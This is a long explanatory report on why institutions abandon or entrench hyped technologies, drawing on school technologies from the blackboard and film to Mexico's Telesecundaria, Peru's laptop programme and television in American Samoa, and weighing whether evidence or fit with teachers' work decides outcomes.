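# What determines whether institutions abandon or entrench a hyped technology

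## What it means for an institution to abandon or entrench a technology

Public institutions regularly buy new technologies with great expectations, but what happens afterwards varies. Schools provide the fullest record. According to Trotter's *Technology and Its Continual Rise and Fall* (1999), American educators have been offered nearly every technology since 1900 that changed how people produce or spread knowledge, from the phonograph to the World Wide Web. Schools kept some for generations, dropped others after about a decade, and left many in place with few teachers using them.

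The technologies that institutions keep do not obviously have stronger support or better evidence at the time of purchase than the ones they abandon. Two examples reached American education in the first decades of the nineteenth century. One was the Lancasterian schoolroom, a hall designed by the London teacher Joseph Lancaster to seat a thousand or more pupils under a single teacher, with older or abler pupils leading the others in reading. DeWitt Clinton, the mayor of New York, called it "a blessing sent down from Heaven". According to History News Network's *A History of Technological Hype*, reformers in several cities invested heavily in the system without basic research into whether it worked, and it failed. The other was the blackboard. *An Officer and a Scholar* (Phillips, 2015) traces its early American use to the military academy at West Point, where cadets stood at the board and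 recited before their examiners. Its promoters had no controlled trials either, but it still hangs in many American classrooms two centuries later.

### Adoption, use and what follows

People who call a school technology a success or a failure usually conflate several things, including adoption and use. *Adoption* is an institution's decision to buy or authorise a technology. *Use* is how often, and for what, staff or the public work with it. The two differed widely in American schools in 1999, when purchase figures alone would have suggested success. Nine schools in ten had internet access by then, Trotter reports, and there was a computer for every six students, a level that radio, film and television never reached. Yet Larry Cuban, a historian of education at Stanford, described a "paradox of increasing access and infrequent use" in Education Week (1999). Fear of computers does not explain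 this well, since about seven teachers in ten had computers at home and prepared lessons on them. Six years earlier, an essay in Education Week (1993) had cited findings from the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of the US Congress, that 11th-grade computer users seldom used computers in academic subjects, and that when they did, the purpose was often to learn about computers.

What an institution uses a technology for matters as much as how often it uses it. West Point used the blackboard to examine and discipline cadets. In English elementary schools after 1870, teachers used it to show a crowded class a model to copy (Wylie, 2012, *Teaching manuals and the blackboard*).

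*Abandonment* is the end of an adoption, either because the institution formally decides to withdraw or because it lets a contract or replacement cycle lapse. Lapses are easy to miss. Schools that had tried instructional television phased it out quietly when their grants ended, so a researcher who looked only for school-board votes against it would find little evidence of abandonment. *Disuse* means that an institution still owns or pays for a technology that hardly anyone uses. According to Trotter, most of the century's classroom inventions did not disappear, but only a few keen teachers kept using them, and only occasionally. An auditor who relied on an inventory would count these inventions as adopted, even though an observer in the classroom would rarely see them used.

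A technology is *entrenched* when an institution keeps renewing it after the publicity, the first subsidy and the original champions are gone. The blackboard meets this test. Claudius Crozet, the French-trained mathematician who built West Point's geometry course around it, left seven years after arriving in 1816, yet observers in the 1860s found the curriculum hardly changed. In England, a government committee had classed the blackboard as a necessity by 1844, which let schools buy it with state grants. A handbook for school managers still listed it as a necessity sixty years later.

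Older research on city government uses a related term, "routinization", for the process by which new practices become standard. RAND's *Changing Urban Bureaucracies* studied this process in six kinds of innovation, including computer-assisted instruction and police computer systems. Entrenchment as defined here requires less, because an institution can entrench software that nobody uses by renewing the licence every year.

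Everett Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread dominates research on consumers, called the decision to reject something already adopted "discontinuance". That one word is usually enough for a household, where the person who buys a product is often the person who uses it. Institutions need more terms because they divide these roles. In a school system, for example, a board buys the technology, teachers decide how to run their lessons, and pupils have little say. Even among consumers, researchers have seldom studied what happens after the purchase. Vrain, Wilson and Andrews set out to fill this gap in *Rejection of innovations* by surveying British users of 16 digital products and services in 2019 and again in late 2020. Of the 350 adopters they followed, 168 had stopped using what they had adopted.

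### Category and vendor

A *category* of technology, such as the graphing calculator, and a *vendor* that supplies it, such as Texas Instruments, can each become entrenched without the other. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) are university-style courses that anyone can join over the internet. *A Decade of MOOCs* (Shah, 2021) reports that the company 2U bought edX, one of the largest MOOC providers, for $800 million in 2021, and that edX lost its non-profit status. The category carried on, with 40 million new learners signing up that year, according to Class Central's *By The Numbers*. The reverse happens when a school district stays with one software vendor while the product under contract turns into something else. Predicting that schools will keep AI is therefore different from predicting that they will keep a particular company's chatbot, and the second prediction is much easier to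 get wrong.

Whether a technology counts as abandoned or entrenched can also depend on how broadly it is defined. Film projectors have gone from schools, but teachers still show moving pictures, having switched first to videocassettes and then to computers. A count of projectors alone would therefore show abandonment, even though the use of moving pictures in lessons is entrenched.

### A chronology of school technologies

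The table follows Trotter for most outcomes up to 1999. It describes American schools, except that MOOCs belong mainly to universities and adult learners.

| Technology | Main period of promotion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 1920s–1930s | Occasional use; textbooks stayed |
| Radio | 1920s–1930s | Schools largely dropped it |
| Duplicators and overhead projectors | Mid-century, with little publicity | Entrenched until newer devices did the same jobs |
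| Language laboratories | Late 1940s–1960s | Common for two decades, then largely replaced |
| Instructional television | 1950s–1960s | Schools phased it out as grants ended |
| Teaching machines and programmed instruction | 1950s–1960s | The machines went; the step-by-step method passed into software |
| Videocassette recorders | 1970s–1980s | Wide use, under the teacher's control, until newer formats arrived |
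| Desktop computers and the internet | 1980s–1990s | Schools kept buying; classroom use lagged for years |
| MOOCs | From 2012 | Publicity fell while enrolment grew |
| Tablets and laptops for each pupil | 2010s–early 2020s | Some large purchases collapsed; cheap laptops became ordinary equipment |
| Generative AI | From late 2022 | Adoption under way; outcome open |

### Measuring hype

In *Being Skeptical of Technology*, Cuban defines hype as over-promising. Measuring over-promising requires first deciding what a fair promise would have been, so researchers measure attention instead. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) notes that they have used news coverage, publications and web searches. The best-known description of how attention changes is the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, in which a technology's visibility rises sharply,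 collapses and partly recovers. The 2014 paper derives similar curves from a simple model with two waves of publications and patents, one for a scientific idea and a later one for its applications. If the model is right, a trough in attention may only be the gap between the two waves, so it doesn't necessarily mean that users have abandoned the technology.

The most informative count for this question is of management techniques, such as "business process reengineering". Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Clashing Fashions and Institutions*, took 579 technique labels from a database of business publications and noted the first and last year, between 1971 and 2012, in which an article appeared under each. From these dates they estimated a *hazard rate*, the chance that a technique still being written about at the start of a year stops being written about during it.

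The study tested two opposing theories of how a technique's risk of disappearing changes with age. If techniques are fashions, the risk should rise, because consultants and publishers profit by replacing old ones. It should fall if techniques are institutions, because people gradually stop imagining alternatives. The data fitted a curve that rose to a peak at 18 years and then fell, rather than a steady rise or a steady fall. On these figures, the risk is still growing for a technique that has lasted ten years.

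The 18-year figure needs care when applied to schools. The 579 labels supply 17,717 technique-years, an average of about thirty years each. That is long for a fashion, probably because a label counted as alive as long as one article a year used it. Raising the threshold to five articles did not change the pattern. So 18 years is probably the age at which a label is most likely to die out, and the technique may have fallen from favour long before. Techniques already old in 1971 also enter the data as if they were new. Still, in a separate comparison of 25 techniques, article counts correlated with the use that organisations reported in surveys.

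Press coverage of MOOCs fell while enrolment grew. Kovanović, Joksimović and colleagues (2015), in *What public media reveals about MOOCs*, collected 3,958 news articles and found that by the second quarter of 2014 coverage had fallen almost 50% from its peak in the third quarter of 2013. Downes, who had co-taught the first public MOOC in 2008, objected to talk of the end of MOOCs by quoting an estimate that enrolment had risen from 16–18 million students to 35 million in one year. Class Central put the total outside China at 220 million by 2021. Coursera's *2026s fastest growing skills and top learning trends from 2025* (2025) gives 191 million learners for that company alone, with enrolments up 14% on the year. These figures come from businesses with an interest in the market and measure sign-ups rather than completed courses, but they still show that the fall in coverage did not mean MOOCs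 had been abandoned.

Publicity may also help cause the outcome that an observer hopes to infer from it. Kovanović and colleagues cite inBloom, a non-profit that received $100 million from foundations to bring data analytics into schools. It closed after teachers, parents and activists took their worries about pupils' privacy to the press.

### Why the record is hard to read

Writers tend to choose their cases by fame. Edgerton (1999) argues in *From innovation to use* that historians of technology mostly study innovation and confuse it with technology in general. Shapin adds in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology* that we are often less aware of the more significant technologies. The table shows a mixed record for school technologies that came before the computer, but nearly all of them faded if the duplicators, the overhead projector and the videocassette recorder are left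 out. The *base rate*, the share of past cases that ended in a given way, therefore depends heavily on who chose the cases.

Research on the spread of innovations, by contrast, has a strong bias towards successful adoption, according to Vrain and colleagues. Reputation is also a weak guide to which institutions are innovative. Pincus and Williams (1979), in *Planned change in urban school districts*, studied five districts that others had recommended as innovative. Only three met the study's criteria, and those tended to become less innovative over time. Cuban (2016), in *The Bipolar Literature on Technology in U.S. Schools*, finds that the literature on computers in schools is split between enthusiasts and sceptics, and that many of the success stories rely on teachers' own reports. Much of what people know about film, radio and television in schools comes from Cuban's books. He is a declared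 sceptic, so it makes sense to look for cases he would not have picked, though his scepticism is no reason to doubt his facts.

Technologies can also become so entrenched that people stop noticing them. Phillips writes that by the Civil War, Americans took the blackboard so much for granted that its importance was easy to overlook. Abrahamson and colleagues note that paid vacations for employees were once a management technique, promoted in the same era as company churches and company towns. The churches and towns went out of fashion, but paid vacations lasted so well that hardly anyone now thinks of them as a technique. A label can disappear from print because the practice died out or because it became routine, and a count of articles will look the same in both cases. Any list of "educational technologies" is therefore likely to leave out some of the most entrenched ones.

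The causes of abandonment are also hard to separate. Instructional television faced teachers who feared for their jobs, timetables that schools could not easily align, and grants that ran out, so most theories of abandonment can explain its decline. Evaluations tend to come too late to show whether poor results started a retreat. *The pendulum of educational innovation* (2016) summarises the education researcher Robert Slavin's account, in which controlled studies report disappointing results after interest in a programme has flagged. Cuban's article *Computers Meet Classroom* describes much the same order for classroom machines: limited adoption, disillusioned teachers, studies showing small effects, and finally blame for the teachers. If this order is right, published results cannot have started the retreat, but teachers could have seen poor results in their own classrooms well before the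 studies appeared.

There are five competing explanations for this record. The first is that institutions keep what improves learning and drop what does not. The second is that tools last if they extend teachers' existing lessons and fade if they require a different kind of lesson. The third, the budget explanation, is that survival depends on whether regular funds take over when the first grant or subsidy ends. The fourth, based on switching costs, is that institutions often keep a product because changing supplier or doing without would take more money and time, and cause more disruption, than another renewal. The fifth, the political explanation, is that technologies last while organised groups defend them, or while owning them makes an institution look modern and well run.

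## The view that results decide

Advocates of evidence-based policy hold that public bodies can learn which programmes work. Evaluators measure and publish a programme's effects, and officials who must answer for outcomes use the findings to decide whether to expand or close it. On this account, schools kept the blackboard because pupils learned from it, and the Lancasterian schoolroom disappeared because pupils didn't learn there. The process may take years, but useful technologies should eventually outlast useless ones.

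Results can decide policy only if several conditions hold. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) examine whether political leaders value research, whether findings change their beliefs, and whether they then adopt policies they would otherwise have passed over. Officials must also be willing to stop something they already pay for, and someone must first measure the results. Measurement, at least, has grown fast. Economists registered more than 2,500 randomised controlled trials, experiments that assign people or places to a programme at random, in the years after the American Economic Association opened its registry in 2013.

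The view therefore predicts that good technologies will last, that institutions will change their decisions after findings arrive, and that officials who have seen a finding will act differently from those who have not.

### A programme that worked and lasted

Mexico's Telesecundaria is the best example for this view among school technologies, because it survived while most other school television did not. The government began it in 1968, when it could not find enough qualified secondary teachers willing to work in remote villages. Pupils in grades 7 to 9 attend a small school, usually with one class per grade. In each subject, they watch a televised lesson for about 15 minutes and then work from a printed guide for 35 minutes. A single teacher supervises the class in every subject, whereas an ordinary secondary class has six to eight specialist teachers. By 2016 the television schools taught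 1.4 million pupils, about a fifth of Mexico's lower secondary enrolment.

Fabregas and Navarro-Sola (2025), in *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations*, estimated how these schools affected people who grew up near them. About 13,000 opened between 1980 and 2000, at different times in different municipalities. For each municipality and birth cohort, the researchers calculated the number of television schools open per 50 children of secondary age when the cohort was 15, and called this density high if it exceeded the sample median. They then used the 2010 census to compare people young enough to benefit when their municipality passed the median with people already too old. They used municipalities that never passed it to estimate how much younger and older cohorts would have differed anyway.

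High density raised the share of people who finished lower secondary school by 8 percentage points, added 0.4 years of schooling and raised hourly earnings by 8%. Monthly income rose by 365 pesos (about $30), which is roughly 870 pesos for each extra year of school. Even assuming no wage growth, Fabregas and Navarro-Sola estimate that the benefits were more than three times the costs.

The census records where adults live, not where they went to school, so migration could distort these figures, although the researchers' checks suggest it does not explain them. A more important limit is that most of the pupils would otherwise have had no secondary schooling at all, so the estimates measure the value of having a cheap school nearby and do not isolate the value of television. An additional ordinary school, relative to the number of children, added about 1.2 years of education, compared with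 0.4 for a television school, though ordinary schools mostly served better-off places.

*The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (Borghesan and Vasey, 2024) directly compares television schools with ordinary ones, following more than 120,000 pupils from the last year of primary school into the first year of secondary. Because pupils choose their schools, a simple comparison of scores would mislead. The study instead uses how much farther away the nearest television school was than the nearest ordinary one, assuming that this distance affects learning only through which school a child attends. After one year, attending a television school raised scores by an average of 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Spanish, which are large effects for a year of schooling.

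They also found that the children most likely to attend television schools gained less than those least likely to. If families chose schools by how much their own children would learn there, the children most likely to attend should gain more. Borghesan and Vasey suggest that the schools' poor reputation may mislead parents, or that families care more about how long a child stays in school than about test scores.

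Telesecundaria worked and it lasted, but it is much less clear that it lasted because officials knew it worked. The number of schools jumped from 694 to 3,279 in 1981, after the federal government struck agreements with several states. In Puebla, according to a local history that Fabregas and Navarro-Sola translate, officials announced 1,500 classrooms and had 300 ready when lessons began that September. Another surge followed in 1993, when the constitution made lower secondary schooling compulsory and the government needed more places. Television schools required fewer teachers, and their administrative cost per pupil was about half that of ordinary schools.

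Officials had some research available in these years, but it was inconclusive. Mayo (1973), in *The Mexican Telesecundaria*, reported on a Stanford University evaluation of costs and learning sponsored by the US Agency for International Development. A later article with the same title reported that pupils did as well as or better than those in conventional schools. Santos, by contrast, found low achievement in the poorest rural areas while national policy was to keep expanding the system. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola describe the earlier research on learning as largely descriptive or qualitative, with mixed conclusions. As late as 2004, The Christian Science Monitor's *Mexico's answer to tight school budgets* attributed the system's popularity to low costs, tight budgets and soaring pupil numbers, while questions about its effectiveness persisted.

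Officials could see without an econometric study that villages once lacking a secondary school now had one. A defender of the view can fairly count this as a result, but any cheap school would have produced it. Evaluators usually use "results" to mean what pupils learned from the lessons, and that remained in dispute throughout the expansion.

El Salvador's school television programme also received a favourable evaluation but did not last. It began with 32 pilot classes in 1970 and reached 1,179 classes two years later. In *Instructional television in the educational reform of El Salvador*, Schramm reported apparent cost-effectiveness, more equal learning gains, and attitudes that were very positive among pupils and generally favourable among teachers. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola nevertheless list El Salvador among the countries that later abandoned their systems. An early report on pilot projects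 cannot show that the programme still worked years later, but if results decide, such evidence should have helped to protect it.

### Whether officials act on findings

Histories like these don't show what officials would have done with better evidence. Hjort and colleagues tested this directly in Brazil, where mayors control many local policies.

In a preliminary experiment on beliefs, they offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the chance to buy the results of studies of early childhood programmes. The officials paid in lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their own estimates towards it, and moved further for larger studies, though study size made less difference than statistical theory recommends. One study had about 11 times as many participants as another, so it should have had about 11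 times the influence on officials' beliefs, but it had 1.8 times the influence. About a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates at all.

The main experiment measured whether municipalities adopted a policy. In late 2016, 1,818 mayors attended a convention for those about to begin a term. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap policy that several randomised trials had found to increase tax payments. At the session, which 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, a local presenter explained the findings and the mayors received a printed summary. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

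In the uninvited group, 31.7% of respondents reported that they did. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. Invitations were random but attendance was not, so this estimate is the difference in policy between the invited and uninvited groups divided by the difference in attendance. Across all invited municipalities, including those whose mayors did not attend, the increase was only about 4 points. The estimated effect of attending is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points.

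This is still good evidence that information can change what governments do. Tax officials in the treated municipalities also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that the findings reached people other than the mayors. But Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. The experiment also gives little support to the idea that mayors respond because they are accountable to voters. Mayors who could not run again because of term limits were no less likely to attend, and not substantially less likely to adopt the letters, but only about one mayor in six was in that position, so the comparison is weak. The mayors also learned about a cheap policy they could add, whereas a school board with a disappointing technology has to end something it already does.

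Evidence from American cities is more relevant to whether officials distinguish good results from bad ones. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that departments in 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioral Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they deal with the public. Each trial tested a change such as simpler wording in a letter or email, and measured whether more people responded. In 2021 the researchers asked every department what had happened next. They counted a change as adopted if the department had used at least one of the tested versions since the trial, so they measured something closer to use than to purchase.

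| Trials | Adopted | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Modified an existing communication | 14 | 21 | 67% |
| Created a new communication | 6 | 52 | 12% |
| All trials | 20 | 73 | 27% |

These departments had run the trials themselves, so ignorance of the findings is an unlikely explanation. Yet the strength of the result made little difference to adoption, and the size of the effect did not predict it. The 118 researchers and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed had guessed the overall adoption rate about right, but expected departments to adopt 47% of the changes with significant benefits. On average, the changes that cities adopted delivered a third of the improvement they would have gained by adopting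 every effective one.

The table includes too few trials, though, to show that evidence has no influence. Ten of the 33 changes with a significant benefit survived, as did ten of the 40 without one. The gap is 5 percentage points, and if the trials are independent of one another, the 95% range around it runs from about −15 to +26. That range includes an effect as large as the one in Brazil. Reliably detecting a rise from 25% to 45% would take about 90 trials in each group. The sample makes it hard to believe that results decide nearly everything, but they could still matter a fair amount.

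The 55-point difference between existing and new communications (range roughly 33 to 77) is too large to dismiss in the same way. Departments were not randomly assigned to revise an old letter or write a new one, so other differences between the trials may account for part of the gap, although it remained after the researchers' checks. Money is one possible cause, since a new mailing needs postage and perhaps a new budget line, but DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They favour organisational inertia as the explanation. A department that already sends a letter every year will send the improved version with little need for a decision, while a new letter needs someone to remember and schedule it. Departments that still employed the staff member who had worked on the trial adopted 33% of the changes, against 19% elsewhere,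 which fits this explanation, but the difference is not statistically significant.

All of this evidence concerns letters and emails, and it is unclear whether results would matter more or less in decisions about classroom technology. A city can change a letter at almost no cost. If good results do not decide the matter even then, they may have less influence where acting on them means cancelling a contract and retraining staff. But officials may read the evidence more carefully when millions are at stake than when they are choosing between two versions of a reminder.

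### Laptops in Peru

Peru's laptop programme is closer to the purchases that schools make, and the evidence on it is unusually good. The programme used laptops from One Laptop per Child, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab. In 2005 the project's team announced a durable laptop for children in poor countries. The team advertised a price of $100, but governments paid about $200. Peru became the largest customer, with 902,000 laptops.

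Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, tracked 531 rural primary schools through ten years of records. A random draw had placed 296 in the programme and left 235 as a comparison group. By the end of 2009 the programme schools had one laptop per pupil, loaded with 39 applications and about 200 electronic books, but generally no internet connection. The comparison schools had almost no laptops until 2011.

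The laptops did not raise achievement. Cueto and colleagues followed successive classes of second-graders through the national examinations from 2009 to 2016, and the results were precise enough to rule out average gains above 0.05 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.03 in reading. Pupils from programme schools did no better in secondary school and were no more likely to enter university. The 2024 version of the paper found some evidence of harm to grade progression: 87% of primary pupils in the comparison group moved up each year, and the share in programme schools was about one percentage point lower. That version also reported fewer pupils finishing primary school on time, but the finding weakened once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes tested. The 2025 version reports no significant effect on completing primary or secondary school.

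Pupils did learn to use the laptops. In a 2013 survey of 140 of the schools, their skills with these particular machines were 0.41 standard deviations higher. The gain in general computer skills was smaller and less certain, and there was no gain in internet skills or overall cognitive skills. Whether the programme failed depends partly on what the government wanted from it, because it made children somewhat more familiar with computers but did not improve their reading or mathematics.

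Giving every child a laptop added little to computer use in class, which helps to explain the disappointing scores. Teachers in the comparison schools reported using computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and teachers in the programme schools reported only 0.8 hours more. The programme teachers were much more likely to have received training, but their own digital skills did not improve.

The government expanded the programme before it had results. It started in 2008 with 40,000 laptops for about 500 schools in the poorest regions. It also chose to include in the programme all 105 one-teacher schools from the original draw, so the researchers had to leave them out of the study. An earlier trial, in 320 other schools from the same draw, found no effect on achievement or enrolment after 15 months. The government decided that the comparison schools in that trial would also get the programme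 once the study ended in 2011. From that year it also sent laptops to comparison schools in the longer study, and those schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil by 2019. Cueto and colleagues say the government sent these laptops because it wanted other rural schools to have educational technology too. Between 2020 and 2022, Peru distributed a million tablets.

Some of these decisions may not show that officials dismissed the findings. Governments often promise the comparison group a programme once a trial is over, which could explain the decision about the 320 schools. The tablets came during the pandemic, when schools were teaching remotely, and served a different purpose. Still, the view predicts that the evaluation would have ended the programme, and it did not. Officials evidently did not require a favourable result before sending out more laptops, and the schools that had received them in 2009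 still had about one per pupil a decade later.

### When evidence arrives late or not at all

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply to most of these cases that officials can't act on findings that don't exist yet. Mexico had run television schools for over fifty years when Borghesan and Vasey noted how little research there was on whether they worked. Large evaluations of language laboratories came after many American schools had bought the equipment. Early findings can also mislead officials, because some effects take years to appear. Cueto and colleagues cite a separate study of internet access in Peruvian schools, in which test scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year but by 0.06 to 0.11 after five.

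This reply is a good argument for earlier and longer evaluations, but it weakens the claim that results decide what institutions do. If officials lacked the evidence when they expanded Telesecundaria, something other than evidence must have decided the expansion. The reply also does not explain what happened in the American cities, where departments had the results of their own trials.

Defenders of this view could define results more loosely, as what teachers see in their own classrooms before any study appears. Teachers' judgement may well reach the people who decide on renewals. But a teacher may stop using a machine because pupils learn little from it or because it is a nuisance to set up, and an outside observer can't tell which. Defenders can count such cases as support only if they have evidence that teachers were responding to what pupils learned.

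An experiment on renewal decisions could provide convincing support for this view. Suppose researchers gave a sound evaluation of a product to a randomly chosen half of several hundred school districts that were about to renew it. If the evaluation found no benefit, the informed districts should cancel noticeably more often than the others. If it found a large benefit, they should renew more often, including where money was short. Such an experiment is feasible because trials of AI tutoring are appearing while many schools are still choosing what to buy. If the informed districts renewed a product with no measured benefit as often as the rest, defenders of the view could no longer argue that the evidence came too late.

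## The view that fit with teachers' work decides

Cuban (1996), in *Techno-Reformers and Classroom Teachers*, argues that which machines American teachers took up during the twentieth century depended on how well they fit the practical demands of classroom work. For example, a teacher might leave a film projector unused, even if pupils learn from films, because it has to be booked, the room has to be darkened, and thirty adolescents have to be kept quiet when the reel breaks. Officials and business leaders had usually blamed low use on teachers' lack of equipment, knowledge or skill.

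### What a teacher needs from a machine

The argument starts from teachers' working conditions. A school groups children by age and gives 25 to 35 of them to one teacher for a short period. That teacher has to keep order, cover the syllabus, and set enough work and tests to decide who moves up a grade. The public also expects the teacher to know each child and to encourage independent thought while teaching everyone to behave. Talking to the whole class from the front is a workable compromise between these demands, and a machine that disrupts it creates extra work that people outside the classroom rarely see.

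Teachers therefore have their own idea of efficiency. They ask how long it takes to learn to use a machine, whether it will be useful in more than one kind of lesson, how often it breaks down and who will fix it. They also ask whether pupils will become disruptive while using it, and whether it will weaken their own authority. What pupils will get out of it matters too, but only as one consideration among several.

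On this account, low use is often a reasonable decision. In *The dubious promise of educational technologies* (Cuban and Jandrić, 2015), Cuban objects to "laggards", Everett Rogers's label for the slowest adopters, because teachers sometimes have good reasons not to adopt a technology.

Cuban writes that school boards and administrators bought buses, telephones, film projectors and computers without consulting teachers, but that teachers decided whether to use what arrived in their classrooms. Administrators readily adopted machines that eased their own work, from electric bells in the 1920s to automated payrolls and timetables in the 1960s. Schools that mechanised their offices so willingly can't have been averse to technology in general. Technology seems to do well where the people who choose it also have to work with it.

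Individual habits might explain a decade of low use, but they can hardly explain a century of it. To explain the longer pattern, holders of this view rely on the *grammar of schooling*, a phrase that Cuban introduced in the 1990s with his fellow historians David Tyack and William Tobin. Tyack and Tobin define it as the regular structures and rules that organise the work of instruction, according to *The Grammar of Schooling*, a set of extracts compiled by the National Center on Education and the Economy (NCEE). These include fixed periods, separate subjects, age grades and self-contained classrooms. People follow them without thinking, much as they follow the grammar of a language, but notice at once when someone breaks them.

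Reformers have tried ungraded schools, periods of varying length, courses that merge subjects, and teams of teachers. Most of these experiments did not last long. Tyack and Cuban argue that the usual way of organising schools lasts because it lets teachers predictably do what boards, principals and parents expect, which is to control behaviour, teach pupils of mixed ability and sort them for later life. Hubbard and Datnow, in another extract collected by NCEE, add that parents and teachers may judge a school by the ones they attended.

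### Film, radio and television

Film had the most famous promoter, Thomas Edison, who predicted in 1922 that it would largely replace textbooks (Hill, 2014, *Classroom tech*). B. A. Aughinbaugh, an Ohio enthusiast, wrote that film would spare pupils the mechanical labour of reading, according to Education Week. Both hopes fit what Cuban (1986), in *Teachers and Machines*, calls a dream of productivity, in which pupils take in more while teachers do the same work or less. Progressive educators hoped instead that film and radio, among other means, would make classrooms less dependent on the teacher's talk (Cuban, 1990, *Reforming Again, Again, and Again*). Neither the promoters nor the progressive educators started from the daily problem of running a class.

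Teachers had to deal with the practical problems of using film. Hill reports that films were expensive, projectors were unreliable, and the right film for a class was hard to find. Cuban mentions a high school where one projector served the entire social studies department. By the 1950s, only a small number of teachers used film seriously.

The later history of moving pictures is some of the best evidence for this view. Cuban counts the videocassette player among the machines that most teachers ended up using. A teacher could keep a videocassette on a shelf, start it at the right scene and stop it when a pupil asked a question. Videocassettes were easier to show than film, but any doubt about whether pupils learn from moving pictures applied equally to both. The cost had also fallen, so the budget explanation can account for part of the adoption.

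Radio required no projector and no search for the right reel. School boards, universities and the networks CBS and NBC paid for lessons that promoters called "textbooks of the air". But stations set the broadcast times, so a class that was behind heard the lesson anyway, and a class that met in another period missed it. Nobody could replay the difficult parts. Teachers' use of radio settled into the same pattern as their use of film.

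Television added pictures and attracted far more money. The Federal Communications Commission licensed educational stations from the early 1950s, and promoters presented them as an answer to the teacher shortage. According to Hill, the Ford Foundation, the federal government and other backers had put more than $100 million into educational television by 1971. To use the broadcasts, teachers had to give up the central part of a lesson at a fixed time and then resume teaching. Within two decades, Cuban writes, television too had only limited use.

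The overhead projector was introduced in the 1930s with much humbler promises. One advertisement said that teachers could sit facing their pupils with the lesson's notes at hand. The projector worked like a chalkboard that teachers could use without turning their backs on the class, and they could reuse the sheets the next year. The chalkboard itself works in any subject, and almost nothing can go wrong with it.

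The table compares these devices on control over timing, one of the things teachers care about. The last column is based on Cuban, except for the chalkboard entry.

| Device | Who sets the time | Can the teacher stop and repeat? | Regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkboard | Teacher | Yes | Nearly all teachers |
| Overhead projector | Teacher | Yes | Most |
| Videocassette player | Teacher | Yes | Most |
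| Film projector | Teacher, if projector and film are free | With difficulty | A small minority |
| Radio | Broadcaster | No | A small minority |
| Broadcast television | Broadcaster | No | A small minority |
| Desktop computer, to the mid-1990s | Teacher, often by booking a laboratory | Pupils work at different speeds | A small minority |

The pattern is suggestive, but it is based on only seven devices, and anyone who already knows the outcomes can find some feature that divides them. A case in which teachers lost and then regained control is more informative.

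### Television in American Samoa

Teachers in most American districts could leave the set off if they disliked a television lesson, but the government of American Samoa, a US territory in the Pacific, removed that choice. When President Kennedy appointed H. Rex Lee governor in 1961, none of the territory's teachers held a mainland certificate, and many struggled to make themselves understood in English, the official language of instruction. Lee got $40,000 from Congress for a study by the National Association of Educational Broadcasters, which recommended making television the main form of instruction. According to Hack Education (2015), which draws on a book by Wilbur Schramm and colleagues, nobody seriously considered training the teachers better instead. Broadcasts began in October 1964, when four of 26 new schools were complete. Time reported that the whole school system had switched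 to television.

The timetable for grades 7 and 8 in September 1965 shows how little the classroom teacher controlled. The mathematics broadcast ran from 8:00 to 8:20, and the teacher followed it up until 8:45. Five minutes of preparation came before the English drill at 8:50. On most days, six telecasts took up just under two hours of the six-hour day, and the timetable even fixed ten minutes for washing hands. Written directions told teachers what to do before, during and after each broadcast, though the worksheets often reached classrooms long after the lesson. Studio teachers in every subject could use only English words that the English course for that grade had already introduced.

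The system kept the grammar of schooling. Pupils sat in age grades, moved through separate subjects in fixed periods, and had a teacher in the room. If anything, the system enforced that grammar more strictly than the old village schools, where four to eight grades had shared one room. But teachers lost control of the pace, and they complained that they could not spend longer on a topic when pupils needed it. The grammar of schooling alone would not have predicted this trouble, though Cuban's questions about a teacher's authority would have come closer.

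Schramm, who had visited the schools since 1966, described the reaction in a letter of March 1974 that the U.S. House of Representatives printed in the record of a hearing. At the peak in the late 1960s the studios produced 188 programmes a week, and quality suffered somewhat. Meanwhile the classroom teachers were improving, partly by watching the television teachers and partly through college courses, and as they improved they liked following someone else's lesson less and less. After about six years the education department began to cut back, dropping television from some higher-level courses and making it voluntary in many subjects.

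Hack Education reports that in 1973 policymakers let teachers decide whether to use a television lesson. By 1975 the high schools used none. By 1979 an operation that had once made about 6,000 programmes a year was producing a single series.

The elementary schools behaved differently, so that sequence does not strongly support the view. Opinion differed sharply by age. In a 1972 survey, 70.6% of fifth-graders said they learned better with television, against 23.5% of twelfth-graders. According to Schramm's letter, more than three-quarters of elementary teachers and pupils were highly favourable and wanted, on average, about as many television periods as they had. When the department dropped seventh-grade science broadcasts, most of the teachers and pupils surveyed wanted them back.

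*A Study of the Attitudes of Public School Teachers Toward Instructional Television* (Faleali'i, 1976) found a similar division among teachers. Of the 350 questionnaires, 240 came back usable. Teachers generally accepted television and did not see it as a threat to their jobs, and Faleali'i concluded that it had become institutionalised in elementary schools but not in secondary ones. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how many teachers used instructional television.

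Fit explains the difference between elementary and high schools well. The broadcasts gave elementary teachers with shaky English help that college-trained high-school teachers no longer needed. Fit may also help explain why Mexico's Telesecundaria lasted, since each of its teachers had to cover every subject.

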